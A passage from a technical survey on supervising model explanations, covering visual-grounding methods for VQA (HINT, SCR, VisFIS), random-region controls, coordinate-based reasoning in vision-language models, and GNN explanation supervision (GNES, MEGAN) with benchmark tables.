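| Attention, human maps (Selvaraju and colleagues) | 39.5 → 39.4 | 62.9 → 63.2 |
| HINT, human maps | 39.5 → 46.7 | 62.9 → 63.4 |
| SCR, human maps | 39.7 → 49.2 | 63.5 → 62.2 |
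| SCR, written explanations | 39.7 → 49.5 | 63.5 → 62.2 |
| SCR, nouns from question and answer | 39.7 → 48.5 | 63.5 → 62.3 |

Wu and Mooney list HINT at 47.7% on VQA-CP, a point higher than Selvaraju and colleagues do. With the same human maps, SCR therefore leads HINT by 1.5 points using Wu and Mooney's figure for HINT, or 2.4 points using Selvaraju and colleagues' figure.

Nearly all of the improvement on VQA-CP came from yes-or-no questions. HINT raised accuracy on these from 45.2% to 67.3%, but accuracy fell from 12.0% to 10.6% on questions about numbers and rose only from 43.0% to 45.9% on all others. Similarly, SCR with written explanations gained 30 points on yes-or-no questions and 2 points on the others. Wu and Mooney suggest that counting didn't improve because it requires all the relevant objects, while SCR concentrates on one. But better visual grounding should have helped more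 with questions about colours, objects and places too. Avoiding the common training answer is most likely to produce the right answer when the question is yes-or-no.

The results on VQA v2 also give reason for doubt. SCR lowered accuracy on it by more than a point. HINT raised it by half a point, which Selvaraju and colleagues presented as the first time a method had improved accuracy on both datasets at once. However, they had fine-tuned the VQA v2 model on all the training questions, including those without human maps. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) used only the questions with maps in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, and HINT then lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 64.4% to 61.3%. They also found that random image regions raised accuracy on VQA-CP about as much as regions based on human annotations.

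## Why did accuracy also rise when the image regions were random?

Random regions probably raised accuracy on VQA-CP because the extra loss made UpDn rely less on answers that were common in training. This improves accuracy on VQA-CP even if the model uses the wrong regions. Shrestha and colleagues concluded this in 2020, after training with HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR) on regions irrelevant to the question. Researchers later developed a method whose gains do depend on the right regions, and a 2026 study tested random regions on a current model.

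### Relevant, irrelevant and random regions

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained UpDn model on questions that came with explanations, which were human attention maps for HINT and regions matched to written explanations for SCR. They then repeated the fine-tuning with three kinds of wrong regions. To get irrelevant regions, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so a region with a score of 0.9 got 0.1. They made fixed random regions by drawing a score between 0 and 1 for each region and keeping it, and changing random regions by drawing new scores on every pass over the data.

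The table shows accuracy on test questions from VQA-CP and validation questions from VQA v2, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in fine-tuning | VQA-CP, HINT (%) | VQA-CP, SCR (%) | VQA v2, HINT (%) | VQA v2, SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
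| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Training a model on random explanations separates two sources of a gain in accuracy. The improvement over the ordinary model is the effect of having an extra loss, and any further improvement from real explanations is the effect of their content. For HINT on VQA-CP, the extra loss added 8.0 points and the content added 0.1. A study that compares only real explanations with none measures both effects together, so researchers can easily credit the whole gain to the explanations.

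For each method, models trained on relevant regions and models trained on wrong ones were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions, and their accuracies did not differ significantly.

Although total accuracy was equal, the results differed by question type. On questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. Random regions did better on yes-or-no questions, at 74.7% against 70.3%. The relevant regions may therefore have preserved accuracy on some questions that require the image. But ordinary UpDn scored 47.2% on the first group of questions, and with HINT the difference between relevant and random regions there was only 0.6 points.

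### Were the correct answers grounded?

Shrestha and colleagues also checked which region each correct answer was most sensitive to, and counted the answer as properly grounded if that region was among the three most relevant. Only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded, even after training on relevant regions. In one example, the models trained on irrelevant and random regions correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the food was sweet, although the regions that influenced them most contained no food.

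Training on wrong regions gave even lower shares, so the human explanations improved grounding a little. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human maps was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for ordinary UpDn and 0.05 with fixed random regions. But this improvement didn't make the answers more accurate, and the sensitivities are only estimates of what the model uses.

### Why VQA-CP rewards forgetting

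In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in training, and "yes" is more common in testing. Suppose that 70% of the yes-or-no answers are "no" in training and 70% are "yes" in testing. A model that always answers "no" scores 30% on these questions in the test. If fine-tuning makes the model answer at random instead, it scores 50%, still without using the image. On a dataset like VQA v2, where the same answers are common in training and testing, this change would lower the score from 70% to 50%.

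The measured accuracies fit this account. HINT and SCR gained far more on yes-or-no questions than on any others, and both lost about three points on VQA v2. Their accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions also fell, from 84% to between 70% and 76%, depending on the method and the image regions. A model that had learned to use images better would probably not lose so much accuracy on questions it had trained on.

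To test the account directly, Shrestha and colleagues designed a penalty that uses no explanations:

total loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ × BCE(scores, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats every possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. The second term treats all answers as wrong, including the correct one. It is 1.61 for an answer with a score of 0.8 and 0.22 for one with a score of 0.2, so it penalizes the model's most confident answers most heavily.

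Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%, almost as high as with SCR. Accuracy was also similar for each question type, at 69.8% on yes-or-no questions, 11.3% on numbers and 47.8% on the rest, compared with 70.3%, 11.5% and 48.0% for SCR with relevant regions. These results show that a gain of nine points on VQA-CP is not evidence of visual grounding, though they don't prove that SCR works by the same mechanism.

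### VisFIS: a method that needs the right regions

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted this criticism in *VISFIS* and asked whether a different training objective could make real use of human explanations. Their method, Visual Feature Importance Supervision, adds four losses to the usual one. Two hide regions by replacing every number in a region's vector with −1. The other two measure each region's influence using the gradient of the correct answer's score, as HINT does.

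For example, the question might be "What colour is the banana?" and the image might have three regions: a banana, a plate and a window. A person has marked only the banana.

1. Sufficiency: the model should answer correctly from the marked regions alone. The loss is the cross-entropy of the correct answer when the plate and window are hidden. If the model then gives "yellow" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69.
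2. Uncertainty: the model should not know the answer when the marked regions are hidden. The loss is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all answers and the model's output. With only two possible answers, "yellow" and "green", a model that still gives "yellow" 0.9 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives each answer 0.5 has a loss of zero.
3. Invariance: unmarked regions should not influence the output. The method scales the attributions to a vector of length 1, and the loss is the sum of their absolute values over the unmarked regions. For attributions of 0.6 for the banana, 0.8 for the plate and 0 for the window, the loss is 0.8.
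4. Plausibility: the attributions should resemble the human scores. Training raises the cosine similarity between the two, which is 0.6 in this example and would be 1 if only the banana had any influence.

The uncertainty loss directly targets the shortcut of answering from the question alone.

Ying and colleagues tested UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, a sample of GQA, and VQA-HAT. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with exact masks for the relevant ones. They grouped the questions in each dataset by their first few words, then put 80% of each group in either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, chosen at random, and 20% in the other. They chose their settings on in-distribution data, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of earlier work on VQA-CP. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

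| Training | CLEVR-XAI (%) | GQA sample (%) | VQA-HAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| SCR's ranking loss | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
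| VisFIS with random explanations | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

The losses from HINT and SCR had improved accuracy on VQA-CP by seven to ten points, but they barely improved it here. VisFIS improved both kinds of accuracy on all three datasets. When trained with random explanations, it did worse than a model trained on labels alone, so its gains can't come from the extra losses alone.

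The seven-point OOD gain on CLEVR-XAI may be unusually large. When Ying and colleagues divided that dataset at random three more times, the gains were between 2.4 and 3.4 points. LXMERT, a stronger model, gained only 1.1 points on the original division.

#### Which of the losses depend on the human marks?

The result of a random control also depends on whether the random regions stay fixed or change during training. A fixed random explanation can do harm, since the sufficiency loss then trains the model to answer "yellow" from the plate every time it sees the example. Hiding a new random set of regions each time is a fairer comparison. Used alone on CLEVR-XAI, the sufficiency loss raised OOD accuracy by 4.1 points with human marks and by 2.3 points with changing random ones, so more than half of the gain required no human explanations.

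Ying and colleagues also replaced the human marks with random ones for one loss at a time, keeping the human marks for the other three. OOD accuracy was 43.8% with human marks for all four losses. It fell to 36.7% with random marks for sufficiency, 39.6% for plausibility and 41.9% for uncertainty. With random marks for invariance it was 44.2%, so the content of the marks did not matter for that loss when the others were present.

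#### Plausible and faithful together

VisFIS did not bring the model's attributions closer to the human scores. On CLEVR-XAI, plausibility (the rank correlation between the two) was 0.29 for ordinary UpDn and 0.23 with VisFIS. Across all the UpDn models trained on this dataset, plausibility was only weakly related to accuracy.

The relationship is clearer in individual answers. Ying and colleagues used removal tests, like those for text, to sort four million predictions by how faithful their attributions were. Among the most faithful attributions, the most plausible accompanied a correct answer about 90% of the time, and the least plausible about 12.5% of the time. Among unfaithful attributions, plausibility made essentially no difference to accuracy.

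This makes sense, because using the banana usually leads to the right answer, while an unfaithful attribution that highlights the banana is uninformative. Ferreira and colleagues' results for text classifiers fit the same pattern, since guided attention became plausible without becoming a better guide to what the classifier used. The four million predictions show a correlation, though, and part of it could be because easy questions produce both correct answers and clear attributions.

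### Missing and mislabelled objects

UpDn depends on its object detector. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, training the model to rely on that region teaches it to answer "cow" when given the features of a horse. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such errors have hidden much of the benefit of grounding methods.

In Reich and Schultz's experiments on GQA, the detected objects contained everything needed to answer only 30% of the training questions. The usual way of choosing relevant regions adds further errors, because it considers only how much a detected box overlaps with an annotated one. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant. When they also required the name and attributes to match, 2.6 remained, so more than half of the marked objects were wrong.

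To correct this, they described each object by its name, attributes and position instead of the detector's usual vector. They then used GQA's annotations to fix wrong descriptions and add missing objects in the training data. They left the detector's errors in the test data, but reported one set of results only for questions whose relevant objects were all present and correctly described. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy on the OOD questions among these, compared with UpDn trained on the same inputs.

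| Method | Trained on detected objects (points) | Trained on corrected objects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention supervision | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |

Even attention supervision, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless, helped once the correct objects were marked. Correcting the training inputs without using any grounding method raised UpDn's accuracy on these questions from 55.9% to 62.5%, a larger gain than any of the methods produced.

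If many of the "relevant" regions in an experiment are wrong, they differ less from random ones, so equal accuracy can reflect poor explanations as well as a poor method. The gains on VQA-CP are still weak evidence for using relevant regions, because a penalty without any regions produced nearly the same gains. Reich and Schultz's main comparison has no random regions, so some of the gains in the table could still come from the extra losses.

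The correction didn't help consistently on VQA-HAT. That dataset annotates only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and its questions often depend more on common sense than on a particular object. The correction also requires complete annotations of the training images, which makes it a tool for analysis.

### Pointing at regions while reasoning

Current vision-language models are language models that also take images as input. Researchers train them to write image coordinates in their reasoning instead of supervising their gradients. To compare a cup with a chair, such a model might first write "the cup at [310, 420]". Usually, the model first learns to imitate examples of such reasoning, then improves through reinforcement learning, in which it writes several responses to each question and training makes the ones with the highest reward more likely.

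Two methods from 2025 reward the use of coordinates without checking whether they are correct. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViGoRL, which ties each reasoning step to a point in the image. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and the coordinates are in a valid format. On SAT-2, a test of spatial reasoning, a model with 3 billion parameters trained this way scored 62.9%, compared with 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

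The coordinates account for only 4.2 points of that 12.9-point gain. The same recipe without them, which still included example reasoning from a larger model, reached 58.7%. On BLINK, a benchmark that ViGoRL had not trained on, the coordinates added 3.1 points. When 20 people checked ViGoRL's coordinates, they judged 72.8% to be in the right place. Sarch and colleagues' main experiments remove the coordinates but do not randomise them, so they do not show whether the coordinates had to be correct to improve accuracy.

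In *GRIT*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with only 20 training questions. The reward gives credit for a correct answer, for at least one well-formed box and, on counting questions, for the right number of boxes. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 72.9% on VSR, a set of questions about spatial relations, and from 55.4% to 62.8% on GQA. They did not compare this with reinforcement learning without boxes, so it isn't clear how much the boxes contributed. Fine-tuning on the same 20 examples without reinforcement learning did slightly better on GQA, at 64.6%. Fan and colleagues used random boxes only to measure how well the written reasoning matched the model's own boxes.

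Other methods do reward correct regions, so they fully count as explanation supervision. TreeVGR, the model from *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025), earns a reward for overlap between its boxes and annotated ones. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct points as well as boxes. If an image has three cups and the model points at two of them and once at the table, it has two hits, one false alarm and one miss. Its score for the cups is then 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.67.

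Zhang and colleagues trained matching versions of a small model, Gemma3-4B, on the same reasoning with and without coordinates. The versions with coordinates did better on two counting and four spatial benchmarks, and on the spatial ones they matched a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. But in *MultihopSpatial* (2026), a reward for correct bounding boxes made the boxes more accurate while answer accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

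#### Random coordinates in 2026

Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the random-explanation control on a current model in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* They trained Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, on about 6,400 examples of reasoning with coordinates, and replaced some of the coordinates with random ones. As the share of random coordinates grew, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks of spatial reasoning and fine detail, but fell steadily on CountQA, a counting benchmark.

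Yan and colleagues also tested trained models by replacing each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model wrote it, then letting the model continue. Changing the coordinates only after the model had finished its response would be a weaker test, because a sentence such as "therefore A is to the left of B" would already contain information from the original ones. TreeVGR lost 0.2 points or less on three benchmarks of spatial reasoning and fine detail, but 3.2 points on CountQA. Yan and colleagues' own model depended more on its coordinates, losing between 2.5 and 4.2 points on the same four benchmarks. When trained entirely on random coordinates, it lost only 0.15 points on the one benchmark they retested, so it had learned to ignore them.

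On VQA-CP in 2020, random regions produced the same gain as relevant ones, whereas on spatial questions even correct coordinates produced no gain over reasoning in words. The table compares the two kinds of reasoning on six of the 11 benchmarks, after reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues trained each version three times, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Task | Words only (%) | With coordinates (%) | Difference (points) |
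|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopSpatial | Spatial reasoning | 61.5 | 58.8 | −2.7 ± 1.9 |
| VSR | Spatial reasoning | 78.9 | 73.3 | −5.5 ± 1.3 |
| ERQA | Spatial reasoning | 43.2 | 42.3 | −0.9 ± 3.0 |
| V* | Small details | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 ± 2.7 |
| CountQA | Counting | 29.2 | 32.6 | +3.4 ± 3.3 |
| FSC-147 | Counting | 6.7 | 8.8 | +2.1 ± 1.4 |

This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' results on spatial reasoning, although both groups tested on MultihopSpatial and VSR, and Yan and colleagues built their training set from Zhang and colleagues' annotations. Yan and colleagues rewrote the reasoning because they found it far too long, and they started from a larger and newer model. Either change could help explain the different results. A stronger model may already locate the objects well enough without writing down where they are, much as stronger text classifiers gained less from highlighted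 words.

The right region matters more when the model gets to see it again. Some systems crop the region a model asks for and show the model an enlarged copy. *VisualNeedle* (2026) replaced these copies with random parts of the image that excluded the target, and accuracy for the two models tested fell to 10.3% and 13.3%, below the 14.3% and 16.3% they reached without enlarged copies. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), random boxes also lowered accuracy. A trained model's own boxes gave 93.2% on V*, close to the 93.7% with annotated boxes. Because these experiments randomised regions only at test time, they show that the finished models use the copies, but not that training required correct regions.

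#### When a place has no name

Yan and colleagues suggest that coordinates help when words can't identify an object. "The red car by the entrance" identifies a car as well as a pair of numbers would. But a model counting 40 identical pebbles has to keep track of which ones it has already counted, and the fourteenth is hard to describe in words.

They tested this idea on artificial images. In one task, the model had to follow a wire through a tangle to find where it ended. It was right 69.3% of the time when it used coordinates in its reasoning, compared with 24.4% when it described positions in words. They then added text labels to the images so the model could refer to places by name. With labels, reasoning in words did better than reasoning with coordinates on this task and on two others, which involved counting shapes and following arrows.

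## How are the explanations of a graph neural network supervised?

An explanation of a graph has to mark both nodes and edges, whereas an explanation of a picture marks regions. Researchers have computed scores for nodes and edges from the gradients of an ordinary graph neural network (GNN), and have also built a network that produces the scores itself. Supervising the explanations with human annotations improved predictions only slightly, but predictions improved by more than ten points when the right explanation was known exactly and training data were very scarce.

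### What is different about graphs?

When a chemist marks a nitro group, the explanation covers its nitrogen and oxygen atoms and the bonds between them. A technique that scores atoms and bonds separately could give those bonds high scores and the oxygen atoms low ones, which makes little chemical sense. The atom and bond scores must therefore be consistent with each other as well as with the chemist's annotation.

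The best-known techniques for explaining GNNs are also hard to use in training. *GNNExplainer* (2019) runs a separate optimisation for every graph. It gives each edge a weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until a small part of the graph is enough to reproduce the network's output. Training with an explanation loss based on these weights would require differentiating through all the steps and restarting the optimisation whenever the network changed.

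*A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini, 2021) fits a GNNExplainer to randomly chosen nodes during training and adjusts the network so that the explainer's error falls quickly. The networks became easier to explain, with no loss of overall accuracy. However, this training gives the network no explanations to match, so it doesn't push the network towards the atoms a chemist would mark.

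### GNES: supervising gradients

Yuyang Gao and five colleagues introduced GNES (GNN Explanation Supervision) in 2021. They used only attributions that follow directly from the network's own vectors and gradients, because these remain differentiable. The score of node n is

M(n) = ‖ReLU( g(∂y/∂F(n)) · h(F(n)) )‖

where F(n) is the node's vector in a chosen layer and y is the score of the predicted class. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the double bars reduce the result to a single number. The functions g and h determine how the gradient and the vector are used. If g leaves the gradient unchanged and h is always 1, the formula gives a plain gradient attribution. If g averages the gradient over all nodes and h leaves the vector unchanged, it gives Grad-CAM.

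The score of the edge between nodes n and m is

E(n, m) = ‖ReLU( g(∂y/∂F · ∂F/∂A(n, m)) · h(F(n), F(m)) )‖

where A(n, m) is 1 if the two nodes are connected and 0 if they are not. The network multiplies by this number when it passes a message along the edge. One can therefore calculate how the output would change if the number fell slightly below 1, even though every edge in the data is either present or absent.

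The explanation loss is the mean absolute difference between these scores and the human marks, added up for nodes and edges. Two further terms need no marks:

consistency = 1/(2N²) × Σ E(i, j) × A(i, j) × ‖M(i) − M(j)‖²

sparsity = (1/N) × Σ |M(i)| + (1/N²) × Σ |E(i, j)|

where N is the number of nodes. The consistency term penalises connected nodes for having different scores, but mainly when the edge between them is important. Suppose a nitrogen atom has a score of 0.8 and a neighbouring oxygen atom 0.2. If their bond has a score of 0.9, the pair adds 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.32 to the sum. If the bond has a score of 0.1, the pair adds only 0.04. Without this weighting, the term would push all neighbours towards the same score and blur the explanation.

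#### Tests on molecules and scenes

The researchers tested GNES on three sets of molecules. The tasks were to predict whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier (BBBP, 2,053 compounds), blocks an enzyme called beta-secretase 1 (BACE, 1,522) or activates the oestrogen receptor (TOX21, 8,014). For BBBP and BACE, they kept structurally similar molecules together when splitting the data, so the test molecules differed from the training molecules more than in a random split.

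Two other tasks used scene graphs from Visual Genome, in which the nodes are objects and the edges are relations between them. In one task the network had to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes, and in the other, country from city scenes, with 1,000 images per class. Keywords in the image descriptions determined the labels, so an image whose description mentioned a cow or a farm counted as country.

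Training used human marks for only 10% of the training graphs, to imitate a realistic annotation budget. For molecules, human annotators marked atoms and bonds that make a molecule reactive or stable, such as functional groups and strongly polar bonds. These marks are reasonable guesses about what matters for each property, rather than records of known causes. For example, a polar bond may have nothing to do with whether a particular compound blocks beta-secretase.

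The table shows the network's AUC, averaged over five runs. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Node error is the mean squared difference between the human marks and the node scores, which are rescaled so that the highest in each graph is 1. The node scores for the ordinary network come from Grad-CAM.

| Task | AUC, ordinary network | AUC, extra terms only | AUC, human marks only | AUC, both | Node error, ordinary → both |
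|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.659 ± 0.011 | 0.662 | 0.665 | 0.676 ± 0.007 | 0.460 → 0.358 |
| BACE | 0.703 ± 0.030 | 0.729 | 0.732 | 0.733 ± 0.010 | 0.483 → 0.391 |
| TOX21 | 0.788 ± 0.010 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.794 ± 0.012 | 0.466 → 0.392 |
| Indoor or outdoor | 0.965 ± 0.001 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.965 ± 0.002 | 0.280 → 0.267 |
| Country or city | 0.965 ± 0.003 | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.975 ± 0.005 | 0.257 → 0.212 |

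Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.0% on one scene task and from 99.1% to 99.4% on the other. The published accuracy and AUC for the country-or-city task are probably swapped, because an accuracy of 99.1% on balanced classes would put the AUC above 0.98.

If the spreads in the table are standard deviations, only the AUC gains on BBBP and on country or city are significant at the 5% level under Welch's t-test. The human marks account for only part of the gains. On BACE, the consistency and sparsity terms alone produced 2.6 of the 3.0 points. Adding the marks to these terms raised the results on the molecular datasets by another 0.4 to 1.4 points. The researchers didn't try random marks, so this further increase could come partly from the extra loss term.

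The explanations moved closer to the human marks on every task, and the error for edges also fell. But the node scores for molecules still differed a lot from the marks. Before rescaling, a score of 0.5 for every atom would have an error of at most 0.25, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for the full method. On BBBP, the two extra terms reduced the node error to 0.375, while the human marks reduced it only to 0.449. This may simply be because sparser scores fit marks that leave most atoms out.

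People also judged the explanations for the scene graphs. One annotator rated each explanation good or bad, a second reviewed the ratings and a third settled disagreements. For indoor and outdoor scenes, the annotators rated 181 of 200 GNES explanations good, compared with 140 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. For country and city scenes, the figures were 165 and 140 out of 190. In one picture of a giraffe, Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal, while GNES also highlighted the fields and the relation between the giraffe and the fields.

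All these explanation scores measure plausibility, and they are computed from the same attributions that the loss guided. There were no removal tests and no checks with an explanation technique that the loss had not guided. GNES also takes its node scores from the last of three layers, after message passing has mixed information between atoms. The network could therefore satisfy the loss without changing which atoms it uses, as text classifiers did with top-layer attention.

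### MEGAN: explanations built into the network

*MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) makes the explanation part of the network's calculation. Each layer of this multi-explanation graph attention network has several attention heads, and each head belongs to one explanation channel, a full set of scores for the nodes and edges.

1. In every layer, each head gives every edge an attention score. The network adds up a head's scores over all layers and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. This is the edge's importance in that channel.
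2. For each node, the network combines the importance of the edges that meet there, then multiplies the result by a score computed from the node's own vector. This is the node's importance.
3. The network adds up the node vectors, each multiplied by its importance, to get one vector per channel. The final layers predict the output from these vectors.

A node can therefore be important only if some of its edges are. GNES encourages nodes and edges to agree through a penalty, while MEGAN's structure links them directly. The importance scores also directly affect the output, because they weight the vectors in the third step.

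#### Positive and negative evidence

For a classifier, a separate explanation for each class can show which parts of the graph support that class. When a network predicts a quantity, such as how well a compound dissolves in water, the explanation usually has only one score per atom. Large carbon structures tend to make a compound less soluble, while certain groups with nitrogen or oxygen make it more soluble. One set of scores can highlight both kinds of structure but cannot show which raises the predicted solubility and which lowers it.

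For regression tasks, MEGAN has two channels, one for evidence that lowers the value and one for evidence that raises it. When no explanations are given, Teufel and colleagues encourage these roles through what they call explanation co-training, in which each channel has to approximate the target from the sum of its node importances alone. The negative channel is trained on graphs whose value is below the training average, and the positive channel on those above it. This doesn't guarantee the roles. In rare cases the two channels were swapped, or evidence that belonged in one also appeared faintly in the other.

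Co-training needs only the target values, so it is not explanation supervision, which also trains the importance scores to match given marks in each channel.

#### The synthetic test

The main test used 5,000 random graphs with coloured nodes. Each red motif added a fixed amount to the graph's target value and each blue motif subtracted a fixed amount, with a little random noise added. The motifs are therefore the exact explanation. The table gives averages over 25 repetitions. Agreement with the motifs is also an AUC, and r-squared is the share of the variation in the target values that the network predicts.

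| Method | Supervised? | r-squared | Node agreement | Edge agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | No | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GNNExplainer | No | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GNES, as published | Yes | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| GNES, changed | Yes | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MEGAN, one channel | No | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MEGAN, one channel | Yes | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MEGAN, two channels | Co-training only | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
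| MEGAN, two channels | Yes | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Teufel and colleagues had to rewrite GNES for this test because the original program handled only two-class problems and one graph at a time. The version that followed the original method did worse than unsupervised gradients. They attribute this to the ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero and so discards motifs that lower the prediction. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value raised node agreement from 0.63 to 0.85. GNES was designed for classification, so the low score of its published form is mostly evidence that it doesn't transfer directly to predicting quantities.

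Supervision raised the r-squared of the one-channel MEGAN from 0.92 to 0.95. The network and its settings were otherwise the same, and the difference is larger than expected from chance over 25 runs. But the two-channel network reached 0.95 with co-training alone, and supervision did not raise it further. The planted explanations seem to have helped only when the network had no other way to separate the two kinds of evidence.

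Teufel and colleagues also trained MEGAN to predict water solubility and a property of light-emitting materials, and to classify the film reviews from ERASER, which they turned into graphs by linking neighbouring words. They trained these networks with co-training and without given explanations, even though the film reviews come with human highlights. All of the paper's results on explanation supervision therefore come from graphs with planted motifs.

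### Did supervision make the explanations more faithful?

Teufel and colleagues also measured fidelity in the single-channel experiment. They deleted the highlighted nodes and edges, measured the change in the output, and subtracted the average change from ten random deletions of the same size. A positive score means that the highlighted parts influence the output more than random parts do. MEGAN scored 1.10 ± 3.03 without supervision and 0.53 ± 0.17 with it.

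Supervision did not improve the score, but these figures are not enough to conclude that it made the explanations less faithful. With a standard deviation of 3.03 over 25 runs, the unsupervised average has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 2.35, which includes both zero and the supervised average. A single run could account for most of that unsupervised average. If 24 runs scored 0.5 and one scored 15.5, the average would be 1.10 and the standard deviation 3.00, but the median would be 0.5, about the same as with supervision.

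Fidelity is also a poor measure for this task. Suppose a red motif adds 2 to a graph's value and a blue motif subtracts 2. Deleting both leaves the value roughly unchanged, so a perfect explanation, which marks both, scores near zero. An explanation that marks only the red motif scores about 2. Teufel and colleagues observed that techniques with a single channel often highlight only one of two opposing motifs, so fidelity can give a higher score to the mistake that supervision corrects. They also note that deletion sets a node's features to zero, which may be an ordinary value in the data.

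The supervised score is much more precise. It is clearly above zero, so the marked motifs influence the output more than random parts of the graph.

For the two-channel networks, Teufel and colleagues avoided the cancellation by switching off one channel at a time and checking whether the prediction moved in the expected direction. Switching off the negative evidence, for instance, should raise the predicted value. The score was 2.06 ± 0.85 with co-training and 2.11 ± 0.36 with supervision, so both networks used their channels as intended and supervision made no measurable difference. Because the test switches off whole channels, it cannot show whether the right nodes within them were responsible.

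*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that several network designs with built-in explanations did not guarantee that those explanations were faithful, and that the same design could be much more faithful on one dataset than on another. It also found that common measures of faithfulness have no natural reference point, which the comparison with random deletions is meant to address.

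In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that many self-explaining GNNs can fail in a worse way, by predicting labels as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach those labels. Such explanations can arise naturally, or an attacker can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. Most measures of faithfulness can miss them, so Azzolin and colleagues propose a new measure that reliably detects them.

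Something similar could happen in MEGAN, because an importance of zero removes a node's own vector from the total but not the information that message passing has copied to its neighbours. Supervising the importance scores doesn't rule this out.

### Random and wrong explanations

Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023), in *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, ran the control missing from the earlier experiments. They adapted the student–teacher test that Pruthi and colleagues had used for text. Two copies of a network start with the same parameters and train on the same graphs, but only one receives explanations. The researchers repeated this 25 times and reported the median difference in test accuracy.

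Each of their 5,000 synthetic graphs contained a red motif, which determined the class, and a blue motif, which was unrelated to the class. With 100 training graphs and the red motifs as explanations, MEGAN gained 12 points. GNES gained one or two points, depending on the network it was applied to, and neither gain was statistically significant. The supervision hardly changed GNES's explanations. Node agreement rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 on one network and from 0.59 to 0.61 on the other, while for MEGAN it rose from 0.64 to 0.94. Teufel and colleagues suspect that GNES has a weaker influence on the network's parameters because its loss depends on a gradient of a gradient.

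MEGAN's advantage disappeared when the training set grew to 500 graphs. The networks with and without explanations both had an accuracy of about 98%, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers then damaged the explanations in two ways. In one experiment, they replaced a growing share of the importance scores with random numbers. The benefit shrank and was no longer significant once about 40% of the scores were random. Even completely random scores did no significant harm, presumably because the network could not learn to reproduce them. In the other, they marked the irrelevant blue motif instead of the red one in some explanations. The benefit remained significant when up to 20% of the explanations were wrong, but when 80% or more were wrong, the network did significantly worse than one trained without explanations.

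MEGAN's gain depended on what the explanations contained, unlike the gain on VQA-CP, where random regions raised accuracy as much as relevant ones. Random explanations did lower accuracy with VisFIS, but that method also trains the answers on the marked regions, while MEGAN's supervision only trains the importance scores.

Marking only the nodes gave the full gain of 12 points, and marking only the edges gave 10. In each case the network also learned to highlight the unmarked kind of element, with an agreement above 0.9, because its structure links nodes and edges. Annotators using such a network may therefore need to mark only the atoms of a molecule, not its bonds.

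#### A test with real molecules

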